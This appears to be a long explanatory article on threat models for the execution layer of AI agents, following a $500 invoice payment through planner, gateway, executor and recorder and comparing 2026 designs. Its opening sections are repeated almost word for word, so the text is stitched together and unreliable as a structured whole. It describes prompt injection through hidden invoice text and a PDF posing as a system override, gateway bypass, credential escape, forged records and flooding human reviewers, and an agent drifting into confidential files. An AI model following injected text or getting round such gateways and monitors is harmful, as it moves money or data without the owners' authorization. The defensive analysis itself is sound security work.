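# Threat models for the execution layer of autonomous AI agents: unauthorized execution, forgery, replay and audit tampering

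## What is the execution layer of an AI agent, and what must a threat model of it state?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model only produces text, so to act it writes a tool call, a structured request to run one operation with given arguments. The software then sends the email, changes the file or moves the money. The components between the proposed action and its effect make up the execution layer. A threat model of that layer states what an attacker, or an agent under an attacker's influence, can do there, which mechanism addresses each attack, and which parts must work correctly for that mechanism to be effective.

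Software can filter a bad sentence before anyone reads it, but a bank transfer is often final, as Errico (2026) points out in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, so a check that runs afterwards comes too late. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for a single connection standard, the Model Context Protocol. A growing share of those tools take actions rather than just read data.

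### One payment, from request to effect

Suppose a clerk at a small company asks an agent to pay a print shop's $500 invoice, number 1042. Company policy requires the finance manager to approve every payment. She approves this one, and the company expects exactly one $500 transfer to the print shop.

The planner is the language model together with the code that shows it a list of tool definitions and turns its output into proposals. The model reads the clerk's request, opens the invoice and emits a call. Errico writes an action as a tuple, a = (t, op, p, id, ctx, ts). Here t is the payment tool, op is the operation "transfer", and p holds the amount, the currency, the payee's account and the invoice number. The field id names the clerk, the agent session and the service account, ctx holds what the session has read and done so far, and ts is the time. The tuple is only a proposal, so no money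 has moved yet.

The gateway allows or denies proposals under a policy. It first rewrites the proposal as a canonical action, a standard form in which "$500" and "500.00 USD" become the same bytes. Because the policy requires approval, the gateway holds the transfer and presents it to the finance manager, whose authenticated decision is tied to this transfer alone. The agent's permission to use the payment tool would not be enough. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) stresses that such permission does not approve every request the agent might send through the tool.

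The executor carries out the allowed action by calling the bank's programming interface with the company's credential. The bank moves the money, which is the effect, and returns a message such as "transfer accepted". This message goes back to the planner and may shape the next proposal. Finally, the recorder writes and seals the record of the decision and the effect. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) proposes a design in which the executor must receive the recorder's acknowledgement before it commits the change.

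| Component | Information it works with | Credentials it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The clerk's request, the invoice text, tool definitions, results of earlier calls | None that can move money, approve a payment or change the policy |
| Gateway | The canonical action, the policy, the clerk's identity, the manager's approval | A key for signing its own decisions, and the means to verify approvals |
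| Executor | The allowed action and the gateway's decision | The bank credential |
| Recorder | Events that the other components send it | A key for sealing the record |

The table follows Rhodes and Kang, who call the executor the Effector and make it the only component whose credentials can make lasting changes. *aiAuthZ* (2026) instead keeps the secrets at the gateway, along with the policy and the users' keys, across a boundary from the agent's machine. In both designs the planner holds no secrets, so its cell in the table is empty. A planner with the bank credential could bypass the gateway's denial by calling the bank directly.

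The bank cannot repair a mistake made earlier in this chain. Surapani and colleagues observe that an action may involve four separate entities: the party that chooses it, the user who asked for the task, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request. The bank sees a valid company credential but not the clerk or the manager. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorizing as granting a principal (the entity that holds permissions) access to something. The bank has authenticated the company, but the execution layer must determine whether anyone at the company authorized this transfer.

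### Why the planner counts as untrusted

An ordinary payment program follows code that an engineer can review. A planner's proposals also depend on the text it reads, some of which comes from strangers. Prompt injection means placing text where a model will read it and treat it as an instruction. The text can be in the user's own message (direct injection) or in material the model processes for the user, such as a web page or an email (indirect injection). In one of Errico's examples, a PDF contains a hidden instruction for the agent, disguised as a system override, to send a summary that includes personal data to an outside address.

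An attacker could try this with the invoice, using white type on a white background to claim that the print shop has changed banks and to give the attacker's own account number. The clerk opening the file would see an ordinary invoice, but the agent would propose a $500 transfer to the attacker's account.

Rhodes and Kang conclude that code review and unit tests offer little protection, because the text that corrupts the planner leaves no observable change in it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Thinker to Society*, place the weakness at the point where trusted instructions meet untrusted data, since an attacker can hide commands in the data.

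*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formalizes the idea by comparing an agent whose model can deviate from its plan with a reference agent whose model must follow the same plan. A function called parse takes an untrusted item, such as the text of an email, and returns either the tool call that the model would read into it or nothing. The injected calls come from what parse returns. I see no need to decide what a malicious sentence looks like under this approach.

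## What is the execution layer of an AI agent, and what must a threat model of it state?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model only produces text, so to act it writes a tool call, a structured request to run one operation with given arguments. The software around it then carries out the request, for example by sending an email, changing a file or moving money. The execution layer consists of the components between the proposed action and its effect. A threat model of that layer states what an attacker, or an agent under an attacker's influence, can do there, which mechanism defends against each attack, and which parts have to work correctly for the defense to work.

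Software can filter a bad sentence before anyone reads it, but a bank transfer is often final (Errico, 2026, *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*), so a check that runs afterwards comes too late. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for a single connection standard, the Model Context Protocol. A growing share of those tools take actions rather than only read data.

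### One payment, from request to effect

Suppose a clerk at a small company asks an agent to pay a print shop's invoice, number 1042, for $500. Company policy requires the finance manager to approve every payment. She approves this one, and the company expects exactly one transfer of $500 to the print shop.

The planner is the language model together with the code that gives it a list of tool definitions and turns its output into proposals. The model reads the clerk's request, opens the invoice and emits a call. Errico writes an action as a tuple, a = (t, op, p, id, ctx, ts). Here t is the payment tool, op is the operation "transfer", and p holds the amount, the currency, the payee's account and the invoice number. The field id identifies the clerk, the agent session and the service account; ctx holds what the session has read and done so far; and ts is the time. The tuple is only a proposal,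 so no money has moved yet.

The gateway allows or denies proposals under a policy. It first rewrites the proposal as a canonical action, a standard form in which "$500" and "500.00 USD" become the same bytes. Since the policy requires approval, the gateway holds the transfer and presents it to the finance manager, whose authenticated decision is bound to this transfer only. The agent's permission to use the payment tool would not be enough because, as *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) stresses, such permission does not approve every request the agent might send through the tool.

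The executor receives the allowed action and calls the bank's programming interface with the company's credential. The bank moves the money, which is the effect. It also returns a message such as "transfer accepted", which goes back to the planner and may shape the next proposal. The recorder writes and seals the record of the decision and the effect. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) proposes a design in which the executor must have the recorder's acknowledgement before it commits the change.

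| Component | Information it works with | Credentials it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The clerk's request, the invoice text, tool definitions, results of earlier calls | None that can move money, approve a payment or change the policy |
| Gateway | The canonical action, the policy, the clerk's identity, the manager's approval | A key for signing its own decisions, and the means to verify approvals |
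| Executor | The allowed action and the gateway's decision | The bank credential |
| Recorder | Events that the other components send it | A key for sealing the record |

The division of labour in the table follows Rhodes and Kang, who call the executor the Effector and make it the only component whose credentials can change anything durable. *aiAuthZ* (2026) instead keeps the credentials, the policy and the users' keys with the gateway, across a boundary from the agent's machine. In both designs the planner holds none of these credentials. If it held the bank credential, it could call the bank directly even after the gateway denied the request.

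The bank cannot correct a mistake made earlier in this chain, because it receives a valid company credential and no information about the clerk or the manager. Surapani and colleagues observe that the party that chooses an action, the user who asked for the task, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may be four separate entities. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorizing as granting a principal (the entity that holds permissions) access to something. The bank has authenticated the company, but the execution layer has to check whether anyone there authorized this transfer.

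### Why the planner counts as untrusted

An ordinary payment program follows its code, which an engineer can review. A planner's proposals also depend on the text it reads, some of which comes from strangers. Prompt injection means placing text where a model will read it and treat it as an instruction. The text can be in the user's own message (direct injection) or in material that the model processes on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email (indirect injection). One of Errico's examples is a PDF with a hidden passage, disguised as a system override, that instructs the agent to send a summary, including personal data, to an outside address.

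An attacker could try this with the invoice by adding a line, in white type on a white background, saying that the print shop has changed banks and giving the attacker's account number. The clerk who opens the file sees an ordinary invoice, but the agent proposes a $500 transfer to the attacker's account.

Rhodes and Kang argue that code review and unit tests offer little protection because text that corrupts the planner leaves no observable change in it. They conclude that containment has to happen after the planner proposes an action but before the action takes effect. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Thinker to Society*, place the weakness where trusted instructions meet untrusted data, since an attacker can hide commands in the data.

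*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formalizes the idea by comparing two agents that run the same plan, where the model can deviate from the plan in one agent but not in the other, which serves as the reference. A function called parse takes an untrusted item, such as the text of an email, and returns either the tool call that the model would read into it or nothing. Injected calls come from these results, so the definition does not have to specify what a malicious sentence looks like.

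*Right to History* (2026) takes distrust of the model as a premise even without an attacker, because agents driven by language models are non-deterministic, lack formal verification and may output anything. This does not imply that the model is hostile, and Errico denies that it is. The premise limits what the design may rely on, so *AGATE* (2026) gives no security weight to a model's own claim that an action is safe or approved. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) derives authority only from an authenticated message by the user. Attachments, retrieved pages and the model's earlier answers may inform the plan, but they cannot authorize anything, even if an attached invoice contains the words "the finance manager has already approved this".

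### The reference monitor

The gateway has an ancestor. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on computers that users with different security clearances had to share. The worrying user was one who already had legitimate access and could write programs, which is close to the position of a corrupted planner. The proposed answer was a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of authorized types of reference. It had to meet three requirements:

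1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. The system always invokes it.
3. It is small enough for complete analysis and testing.

Anderson applied these to GCOS III, a commercial operating system. Most of the system ran in a state that suspended the memory checks, so it failed the second requirement. If the operating system itself was treated as the monitor, it also failed the third, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. Saltzer and Schroeder generalized the second requirement as complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. They also told designers to be wary of reusing the results of earlier checks to save time, because the authority may have changed since.

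For agents, the second requirement is probably the hardest to meet. *Kairos* (2026) notes that a monitor placed where software dispatches tool calls sees only the actions that the agent declares. An agent that can also run programs might reach the bank's website without declaring a payment. *Kairos* therefore isolates the agent and puts the monitor on the only channel in and out. *Tether* (2026) points out that existing monitors for agents assume structured calls whose meaning is known and whose targets appear in the arguments. The $500 transfer fits this assumption because it has an amount field and a payee field, but a terminal command that does the same thing may have neither.

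*Tether* also reports that many production systems have a second language model review proposed commands. Such a reviewer may catch many problems, but it is hard to reconcile with Anderson's third requirement, since nobody can test a language model completely. With a small deterministic monitor, the difficulty is that whether an effect is legitimate often depends on what the user intended, which, as *Kairos* acknowledges, the monitor cannot specify in advance. A monitor that can only allow or block actions will therefore block some legitimate work or let some attacks through.

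### The five parts of a threat model

A usable threat model states the assets, the adversary's abilities, the trusted computing base, the guarantees and the exclusions.

Assets are the things that need protection. For agents that control funds, *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) lists the money, the signing authority, the permission settings, the agent's memory and the logs. The assets in the print-shop payment are similar: the company's balance, the bank credential, the rule that payments need approval, the record, and the manager's approval. The approval is an asset because anyone who can alter or reuse it can use it to spend the company's money.

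The attacker's assumed abilities differ considerably between published threat models. The baseline attacker in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) controls any combination of screen content, retrieved content and tool outputs. Rhodes and Kang assume a stronger attacker, who may compromise the planner outright, observe and resend network traffic, call tools directly and try to fabricate or alter the record, within the limits of feasible computation. In the payment case, this attacker can write the invoice, dictate the planner's proposals, copy the approval in transit and try to reach the bank without going through the gateway, but does not have the manager's private key or the executor's bank credential.

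The trusted computing base is the set of parts whose failure would break the guarantees. For the payment, it contains the gateway, the executor, the recorder, their keys, and the device on which the manager reads and approves the transfer. These parts are assumed to be sound, and that assumption may be untested. *Right to History*, for example, places its kernel in the trusted base and leaves machine-checked verification of the code to future work. A stated list may also be incomplete. *Faramesh* (2026) lists only the component that puts actions in canonical form, the decision engine and the log, but separately assumes that whatever executes the actions obeys the decisions, which makes the executor part of the base too. *AGATE* includes the host functions it relies on, such as the interception of tool calls and the authentic delivery of approvals.

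Guarantees are the properties that hold as long as the trusted parts work and the adversary has no further abilities. The company would want these:

- No transfer happens unless the manager approved it, with the amount and payee she approved.
- One approval yields at most one transfer.
- A denied transfer has no effect.
- Every decision and every transfer has an entry in the record, and a later change to an entry is detectable.

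Exclusions are the harms that the threat model does not cover. Rhodes and Kang exclude broken cryptography and total compromise of the recorder's sealing key, and they state that their design limits what a compromised planner can do but does not prevent prompt injection. Two examples from *Agenra* (2026) also apply to the invoice. The monitor can follow its lookup rule correctly and still pay the wrong account if an attacker has altered the supplier directory, and it cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote into the policy. The company can also lose the $500 with every mechanism working as designed if the manager approves a fraudulent invoice.

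### The cryptographic primitives

The guarantees about approvals and records rest on a few standard tools. In what follows, a is the canonical form of the $500 payment.

A hash function H turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length string. If H is collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output, then in practice H(a) identifies this payment and changes if the amount becomes $5,000. Wang cautions that a matching hash shows only that the details match, not that the action is safe.

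A message authentication code is a tag computed from a message and a secret key that sender and receiver share. If the gateway and the executor share a key, the gateway can send a payment order with its tag, and the executor can recompute the tag and reject orders from anyone who lacks the key. Since both sides can produce the tag, an outside auditor cannot tell from it which of them did.

A digital signature uses two keys, a private one for signing and a public one for checking. The manager signs her approval with the private key, and the gateway can check the signature with the public key but cannot produce one. Rhodes and Kang assume the usual security standard, existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack, which means that someone who obtains signatures on messages of their own choosing cannot produce a valid signature on a new message.

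A nonce is a value meant for one use. The manager's approval includes one, and the gateway stores it and rejects any later request that contains it. If the gateway didn't store the nonce, a copy of the approval would also pass the check.

An expiry time is the moment after which the gateway refuses an approval. If the manager's approval expires at five o'clock, a thief who finds it the next morning cannot use it, provided the gateway's clock is right.

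These pieces are combined into one signed object, Sign(H(a), nonce, expiry). Wang describes a pass of this kind, which is short-lived and covers a single use of one exact action. Before release, a trusted component reconstructs the final outgoing request, and the gate compares it with what the issuer approved, checks the signature and expiry, and marks the nonce as used.

A valid signature on the approval shows only that someone with access to the manager's private key signed exactly these bytes. Someone else may have used her key, or her screen may have displayed a different payee from the one in the bytes she signed. The invoice may also be fake, or the facts behind the approval may no longer hold. A receipt, which is a signed statement that a decision or an action took place, has similar limits. In Wang's system, the receipt records that the gate released the request, and it can survive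 a crash in which the request never reached the outside service. The company therefore has to ask the bank whether the print shop received its $500.

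## Which attacks do the published threat models list?

There is no standard list of attacks on the execution layer. Four designs published in 2026 each have their own list, and these overlap less than one might expect, mainly because some cover the ways an agent can go wrong while others cover the ways the controls around it can fail.

### What each list contains

Rhodes and Kang name six classes of threat without defining them. Their rules and tests indicate what most of the names would mean for the $500 payment:

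- **Unauthorized execution:** the transfer happens without a valid permission.
- **Gateway bypass:** the transfer happens without a decision by the gateway.
- **Deny-with-effect:** the gateway refuses the transfer, but something durable changes anyway.
- **Trace mutation or fabrication:** someone alters, reorders, deletes or invents entries in the record.
- **Replay evasion:** the least clear of the six, since "replay" has two meanings in this literature.
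- **Credential escape:** a credential that can move money leaves the executor, so a transfer may happen without an entry in the record.

These are all failures of the controls, and it makes no difference to them why the planner proposed the transfer.

In the formal model, the attacker wins if a validator (a program that checks a finished execution record) accepts an execution that broke one of the guarantees. If an attacker moves $500 and the record shows no gateway decision for the transfer, the validator rejects the record and the attack counts as a failure, even though the attacker keeps the money. The tests also measure detection. Rhodes and Kang ran 10,000 trials with injected writes that skipped the gateway and 10,000 with tampered traces, and the validator rejected every one. They present this as confirmation that the mechanism works, not as a security result, and leave realistic tests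 of all six classes to a later paper.

Errico lists eleven threats, most of which concern how the agent came to propose something harmful. Five of them corrupt the planner's input: prompt injection, malicious tool outputs, goal hijacking, memory poisoning (false entries in the memory the agent keeps between sessions) and environmental manipulation (altered files or data that the agent takes as fact). A confused deputy is a privileged program tricked into misusing its authority. In Errico's example, the agent deletes a damaged database table because an error message recommends it. Over-privileged credentials, data exfiltration and side-channel leakage concern what the agent can reach and reveal. Cross-agent propagation is the spread of a compromise from one agent to the next.

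The remaining threat, intent drift, can occur without an attacker. For example, an agent asked to prepare a user for a client meeting looks up the account, reads the client's emails, follows a mention of a competitor's prices and ends up opening confidential strategy documents, with a plausible reason for each step. Errico claims only partial mitigation of cross-agent propagation, side-channel leakage and environmental manipulation.

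One incident can therefore appear in both lists. The hidden line in the print shop's invoice is prompt injection in Errico's list. If the transfer then goes through without a permission, the incident is also unauthorized execution in Rhodes and Kang's list.

Human Delegation Provenance (HDP) is a protocol for cases where a person authorizes one agent and that agent passes work on to others. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes a signed token that names the person, states what they authorized and belongs to one session. Each agent that handles the task adds a signed entry, called a hop. The attacker in the paper's threat model can plant text where an agent will read it, intercept tokens, reuse a captured token in another session, forge or alter a token, and insert false hops.

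The appendix of *Faramesh* lists only three threats. An adversary may bypass the authorization boundary, or an agent may reword a proposal so that a rule no longer matches it, for example by writing "500.00 USD" where the rule expects "$500". None of the other three lists includes rewording. The third threat is forged provenance, in which someone fabricates, alters or reorders decision records to misrepresent what the system authorized. A separate set of tests covers five bypass attempts, including reusing an old token for a new action and sending many identical requests at once, neither of which the appendix mentions.

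### The lists applied to the payment

In the table below, "covered" means that the design has some way to prevent or detect the attack under its own assumptions. "Assumed away" means that the guarantee assumes the attack fails. Some of the marks are judgment calls. The marks for Errico refer to both the threat model and the objectives that precede it.

| Attack on the $500 payment | Rhodes and Kang | Errico | Dalugoda | *Faramesh* |
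|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | Covered, as a missing gateway permission | Covered | Covered, by detection | Covered |
| Path around the gateway | Covered if the record shows the transfer | Assumed away | Not mentioned | Assumed away, but tested |
| Effect after denial | Covered if the record shows the effect | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Assumed away |
| Forged approval | Covered for gateway decisions; human approvals not mentioned | Not mentioned | Covered | Covered, as a requirement |
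| Second use | Mentioned, but without a mechanism | Not mentioned | Covered between sessions | Covered, in the tests |
| Altered record | Covered | Covered, as a requirement | Covered for the delegation chain | Covered |
| Missing record | Assumed away, with a failure term | Assumed away | Covered if another source shows the transfer | Assumed away |
| Leaked credential | Assumed away, with a failure term | Assumed away | Assumed away for the signing key | Assumed away |

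None of the four designs fully addresses leaked credentials, because their mechanisms rely on keys that the attacker doesn't have. Rhodes and Kang go furthest, naming the threat and including it in their security bound as a failure probability, ε_tc, which also covers transfers that leave no entry. Keeping this probability small requires sound credential management because cryptography cannot do it, and they do not estimate its value. Errico treats key management as trusted but recommends limiting each credential to a single operation, so that a leak would do less damage.

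The word "covered" needs the most care in the row on bypass. *Faramesh* rules out bypass by defining executors as components with no unmediated access path. It also reports a more informative test, in which an executor that required a signed permission rejected all 10,000 direct calls. But the paper reports "coverage" of 0.9987 with bypass attempts switched on, where coverage is one minus the share of attempts that executed without a valid permission. Taken literally, this means about 13 in 10,000 attempts got through. The paper attributes the shortfall to probes that never received a permission, so the measure may instead count rejected attempts.

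Errico states that every action passes through the system before it reaches a tool. The discussion of architectures qualifies this, since direct web requests, raw database connections and terminal commands bypass a gateway built for one tool protocol. Errico's introduction cites research in which attackers forged approval prompts and manipulated what the user saw, but none of the eleven listed threats is a forged approval. The list also omits altered records, although the specification requires tamper-evident receipts.

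An empty cell can mean that an attack does not apply to the protocol. HDP records delegation and leaves enforcement to the application, so it has no gateway to bypass and no denial to ignore. It also offers limited help with missing records. A transfer without a matching hop leaves a gap in the chain, but people can recognize the gap only if they learn about the transfer from another source, such as the bank statement.

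### Two meanings of "replay"

In HDP, replay means that an attacker captures a valid token and presents it again. Dalugoda limits this by making each token expire, after 24 hours by default, and pass verification only in its own session. A stolen token still works in that session until it expires, and Dalugoda recommends lifetimes of minutes for applications with higher security needs.

Rhodes and Kang also let their attacker observe and resend network traffic, which is the same idea. Their class "replay evasion" is probably something different. The corresponding guarantee, replayability, is that rerunning a recorded execution with the saved inputs produces the same final result and the same lasting changes. For the payment, the second run would read the saved invoice and the bank's saved reply without contacting the bank. An attacker would then evade replay by making the agent depend on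 an input missing from the record, so that the second run diverges. One of the paper's counterexamples works this way.

The difference matters because re-execution cannot prevent a replay attack. If a copied permission produces two $500 transfers and the record contains both, a faithful re-execution reproduces both. The rule on gateway decisions doesn't seem to prevent this either. It requires each effect to refer to exactly one decision that allowed it, but it does not limit each decision to one effect. As written, two transfers could refer to the same decision and pass the check.

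*Faramesh* uses "replay" in both senses. One of its tests replays an old token, while its "replayable" records let an auditor recompute a decision from the same action, policy and system state. Recomputing the decision is a weaker check than the re-execution Rhodes and Kang describe, because it reproduces only the gateway's decision and not what the executor did afterwards.

### Four kinds of adversary

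The models also differ in which adversaries they defend against, and a mechanism that stops one adversary may do nothing against another. For example, session binding in HDP stops a thief who copies the payment token from the network and presents it in another session, but not a corrupted planner, because the token travels with the task and the planner is already in the right session.

The token states what the manager authorized, but Dalugoda leaves it to the application to compare that statement with the action, and none of the seven verification steps checks the transfer. A planner with a token for "pay the print shop" could present it with a transfer to someone else, and the token would still verify.

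An outsider who can only plant text is weaker than either. They cannot produce a signature, and a rule that blocks payments to unknown accounts applies whatever prompted the proposal. But if the text works, the outsider partly controls a planner that holds genuine tokens. Dalugoda concedes that an injected instruction could lead a legitimate agent to record a genuine hop with a misleading summary of what it is doing, and that the protocol alone cannot detect this.

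The harm a credential thief can do depends on which credential is stolen. A captured HDP token is useful for a limited time in one session. A thief with the issuer's private key can sign new tokens in the manager's name, but Dalugoda excludes this attacker from the model. Theft of the company's bank credential is worse still, because the thief no longer needs the approval.

The fourth adversary is a dishonest operator, someone inside the company who runs the gateway or the recorder. *Faramesh* explicitly does not protect against people who deploy unsafe policies, misconfigure the boundary or authorize harmful actions. Errico trusts the policy store and the people who write the policies.

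A record in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one can expose an intruder who changes an old entry but lacks the sealing key, but it offers little protection against the recorder's operator. In one of Rhodes and Kang's counterexamples, the recorder replaces an event after the fact and generates a new seal. Their guarantees don't cover this case, but an auditor may well worry about it most, because the operator keeps the record that the auditor reads.

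### STRIDE, OWASP and MAESTRO

Security engineers had general lists of threats before these four threat models. One is STRIDE, a checklist for any kind of software, whose letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Repudiation means someone can deny an action and nobody can prove they did it.

Most attacks on the payment fit clearly into a STRIDE category. Paying without approval, bypassing the gateway and paying after a denial are elevation of privilege. Forging an approval is spoofing, and so is using a leaked credential, because the bank mistakes the thief for the company. Altering a record is tampering, and a missing record makes repudiation easier. Second use of an approval fits STRIDE poorly, because the approval is genuine and unaltered, and the manager does not deny giving it. No attack in the table falls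 under information disclosure or denial of service.

Narajala and Narayan (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, apply STRIDE to agents and identify nine threats. They classify unauthorized action execution as elevation of privilege and governance evasion as repudiation. Governance evasion includes manipulating logs and spreading an attack over several agents so that nobody can attribute it, and they rate the difficulty of detecting it as extreme. The ratings are qualitative and come from a literature review, theoretical analysis and consultation with a panel of seven researchers and practitioners, without extensive attacks on live systems.

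OWASP, an open-source security community, maintains two lists for agents. The longer one, *Agentic AI* (2025), has fifteen categories according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a secondary source. They include tool misuse, privilege compromise, identity spoofing, and repudiation and untraceability. OWASP (2025) released the shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, in December 2025 with input from more than 100 contributors.

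Several entries in the Top 10 overlap with the payment table. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes identity and privilege abuse as agents reusing, escalating or leaking inherited credentials. It also describes insecure communication between agents as an opening for spoofing. Auth0, an identity software vendor, lists the last three entries as cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. None of the ten titles mentions altered or missing records, so a company that used only the Top 10 could easily overlook the recorder, although the longer list has a category for it.

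MAESTRO, the Cloud Security Alliance's framework, sorts threats by the layer of the system where they arise. The seven layers are the foundation model, data, agent frameworks, infrastructure, observability, compliance and the wider ecosystem of agents. *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026) applies the framework to OpenClaw, an agent that people can reach through WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord.

Huang divides the attacks on execution among several layers. Credentials stored in unencrypted files belong to the data layer, tool misuse through injected messages to the framework layer, audit log tampering to the observability layer, and forged sender identities to the compliance layer. This arrangement lets Huang point to the source file where each problem arises. The remedies for log tampering (checksums, append-only storage and signed entries) are mostly recommendations for features to add, which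 are more useful to a developer than the word "tampering" alone.

Narajala and Narayan wrote in 2025 that MAESTRO and OWASP's agentic threat model were both at an early stage and lacked unified guidance on mitigation. Their criticism came before OWASP's releases that December, so it may be partly out of date.

### What a narrower list gains and loses

The entries in a list confined to execution are easy to check. Rhodes and Kang reduce theirs to five rules that a program can evaluate on a record in polynomial time. For the $500 transfer, the program checks whether the record contains a valid gateway decision. Intent drift is harder to check. Errico proposes to measure it by the distance between numerical representations of the user's request and the agent's action, but someone has to choose the threshold above which the system intervenes, and two competent people could disagree about whether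 an agent has drifted.

Many agent failures fall outside such a list. Zhang and colleagues sort threats into three tiers. The lowest covers attacks on reasoning and memory, the middle covers execution, and the highest covers failures among multiple agents, such as collusion and harmful instructions that spread from agent to agent. Even the execution tier includes harmful chains of individually harmless actions. In Errico's example, an agent reads the customer table and emails the results to a partner, both of which the user is allowed to do. If the policy permits both steps, neither is unauthorized execution, but the company has still leaked its customer data.

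The other large omission from Rhodes and Kang's six classes is attacks on human reviewers. Narajala and Narayan list oversight saturation, in which an attacker generates more alerts and review requests than reviewers can handle, and OWASP's longer list has a similar category. If the agent sends the finance manager 300 payment requests in one afternoon and she approves a fraudulent one along with the rest, none of the six classes applies.

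## How is an unauthorized action stopped before it executes?

The gateway can stop a bad transfer only if it decides correctly and the executor cannot act without the gateway's approval. Most doubts about the published designs concern the executor and whether the planner can reach the bank another way.

### From proposal to signed decision

*Faramesh* describes the decision in detail, so the $500 payment can follow its steps.

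The planner's proposal may arrive as a sentence, a tool call or a protocol message. The gateway extracts what matters for execution and discards the rest, including the model's reasoning and any justification it gives. (A claim that the finance manager has already approved the payment disappears at this point.) It then fills in defaults, replaces synonyms with terms from a fixed vocabulary and puts the fields in a fixed order. The result for the payment might look like this:

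```
actor:        clerk, agent session 88
target:       company bank
operation:    transfer
resource:     operating account
parameters:   500.00 USD, print shop's account, invoice 1042
blast radius: one account
context:      production
```

Next, the gateway converts this canonical form to bytes and computes the hash h = H(a). In a determinism test with 10,000 inputs, the prototype produced a single hash. That is correct for requests that mean the same thing, but a function that gave every request the same hash would also pass. Giving different actions the same canonical form is the more serious error. If the form left out the currency, a decision about 500 dollars would also apply to a request for 500 pounds. It therefore seems safest for the executor to build the bank request from the canonical form alone, so that nothing the gateway discarded can reach the bank.

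*Faramesh* also claims that a plain sentence asking to deploy a service and two differently worded tool calls are all converted to the same form. A table of synonyms can do this for tool calls, but it is harder to see how a deterministic program would do it for free text, which has to be interpreted.

The gateway now evaluates the action with a function d = Eval(a, P, S), where d is the decision, a is the action, P is the policy and S is the current state, such as the total spent today and the approvals received so far. Identical inputs always give the same decision. An approval only changes S and doesn't release the payment directly. At first S contains no approval from the finance manager, so the gateway defers the payment. After she approves, the gateway evaluates the same action again and permits it. But if the company blocked the payee while she was reading the request, the second evaluation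 denies the payment despite her approval.

Finally, the gateway signs a permit that contains h, the policy version, a hash of the state and an expiry time. The executor computes the hash of the transfer it is about to make and compares it with h. It also checks the signature, the expiry, the policy version and the state, and runs the transfer only if everything matches. (A permit should also work only once, which takes a further mechanism.)

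The state check is difficult because someone has to decide which facts the permit should cover. If it covers too many, a harmless change elsewhere in the company invalidates it. If it covers too few, the executor may pay based on outdated information. *Faramesh* sensibly limits the hash to state that is relevant to the evaluation, but someone still has to work out which facts each rule depends on.

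*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) goes further, with a system for agents that set their own subgoals during long tasks. The system rechecks each effect at an atomic commit, so nothing can change between the check and the commit. If the policy or the relevant state changes, it suspends the agent until the agent has a new authorization. In 48 test cases where the plan drifted outside the approved task, the system committed no forbidden state, and it completed all 48 matching harmless cases. A comparison mechanism that checked only sequences of actions let everything through in 11 cases, where the violation lay elsewhere, for example in outdated information. These cases come from a small, fully specified domain. A company could use an atomic commit for its own database, but it can't lock the bank's, so the account balance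 may still change between the executor's check and the transfer.

Checking an action before it executes takes little time. *Faramesh* reports a median of 2.24 milliseconds per decision on one workstation, and Rhodes and Kang report about 2.7 milliseconds for their whole mechanism, including the sealed record. Both measured their own prototypes.

### When the amount changes, or the gateway fails

Suppose someone changes $500 to $5,000 after the gateway has signed. The executor hashes the $5,000 transfer, gets a value other than h and refuses to run it. If the attacker also replaces h in the permit, the signature no longer verifies. The attacker can still ask the gateway for a new decision, but then the finance manager receives a request for $5,000.

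*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* uses the same kind of check for deletions. Before an agent deletes record rec-123, the system computes the deletion's impact and ties a hash of it to the request, so a later switch to rec-124 no longer matches. The system also derives limits from the user's words, because a hash can't catch a wrong amount that the planner proposed from the start. If the user asks for an entry of 23.50, a request for 2350 fails.

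The hash also offers no protection after the executor has checked it. A faulty executor could verify a $500 permit and then send the bank a request for $5,000, so the executor belongs to the trusted computing base.

Under denial by default, the executor runs an action only if the gateway has issued a permit, so nothing runs if the gateway crashes, loses its policy or takes too long to answer. *Faramesh* tested this with timeouts and an emergency stop, and all 200 requests ended in a denial or a deferral.

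The published designs are less strict about blocking unchecked actions than their principles suggest. Errico forbids any mode in which a failure bypasses the policy, but also describes a version that runs inside the agent and can be set to let calls through when the check is unavailable. The recommended setting is to block them. *Faramesh* has a "shadow mode" that records decisions without enforcing them. Such modes are useful for testing a new policy on real traffic, but they can also disable the protection, so the company should guard access to them as carefully as the policy itself.

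Under denial by default, an attacker who can't steal the $500 may still be able to overload the gateway and stop the company from paying anyone. Errico leaves such attacks to other defenses, and Zhu and Wang accept that they remain possible. Accepting this risk in order to block unauthorized actions makes sense for an invoice, but less so for an agent that has to close a valve in an emergency.

### AARM's five outcomes

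*Faramesh* has three possible decisions: permit, defer and deny. AARM, the specification by Errico, requires five:

- **ALLOW:** the transfer goes ahead unchanged.
- **DENY:** the transfer does not happen.
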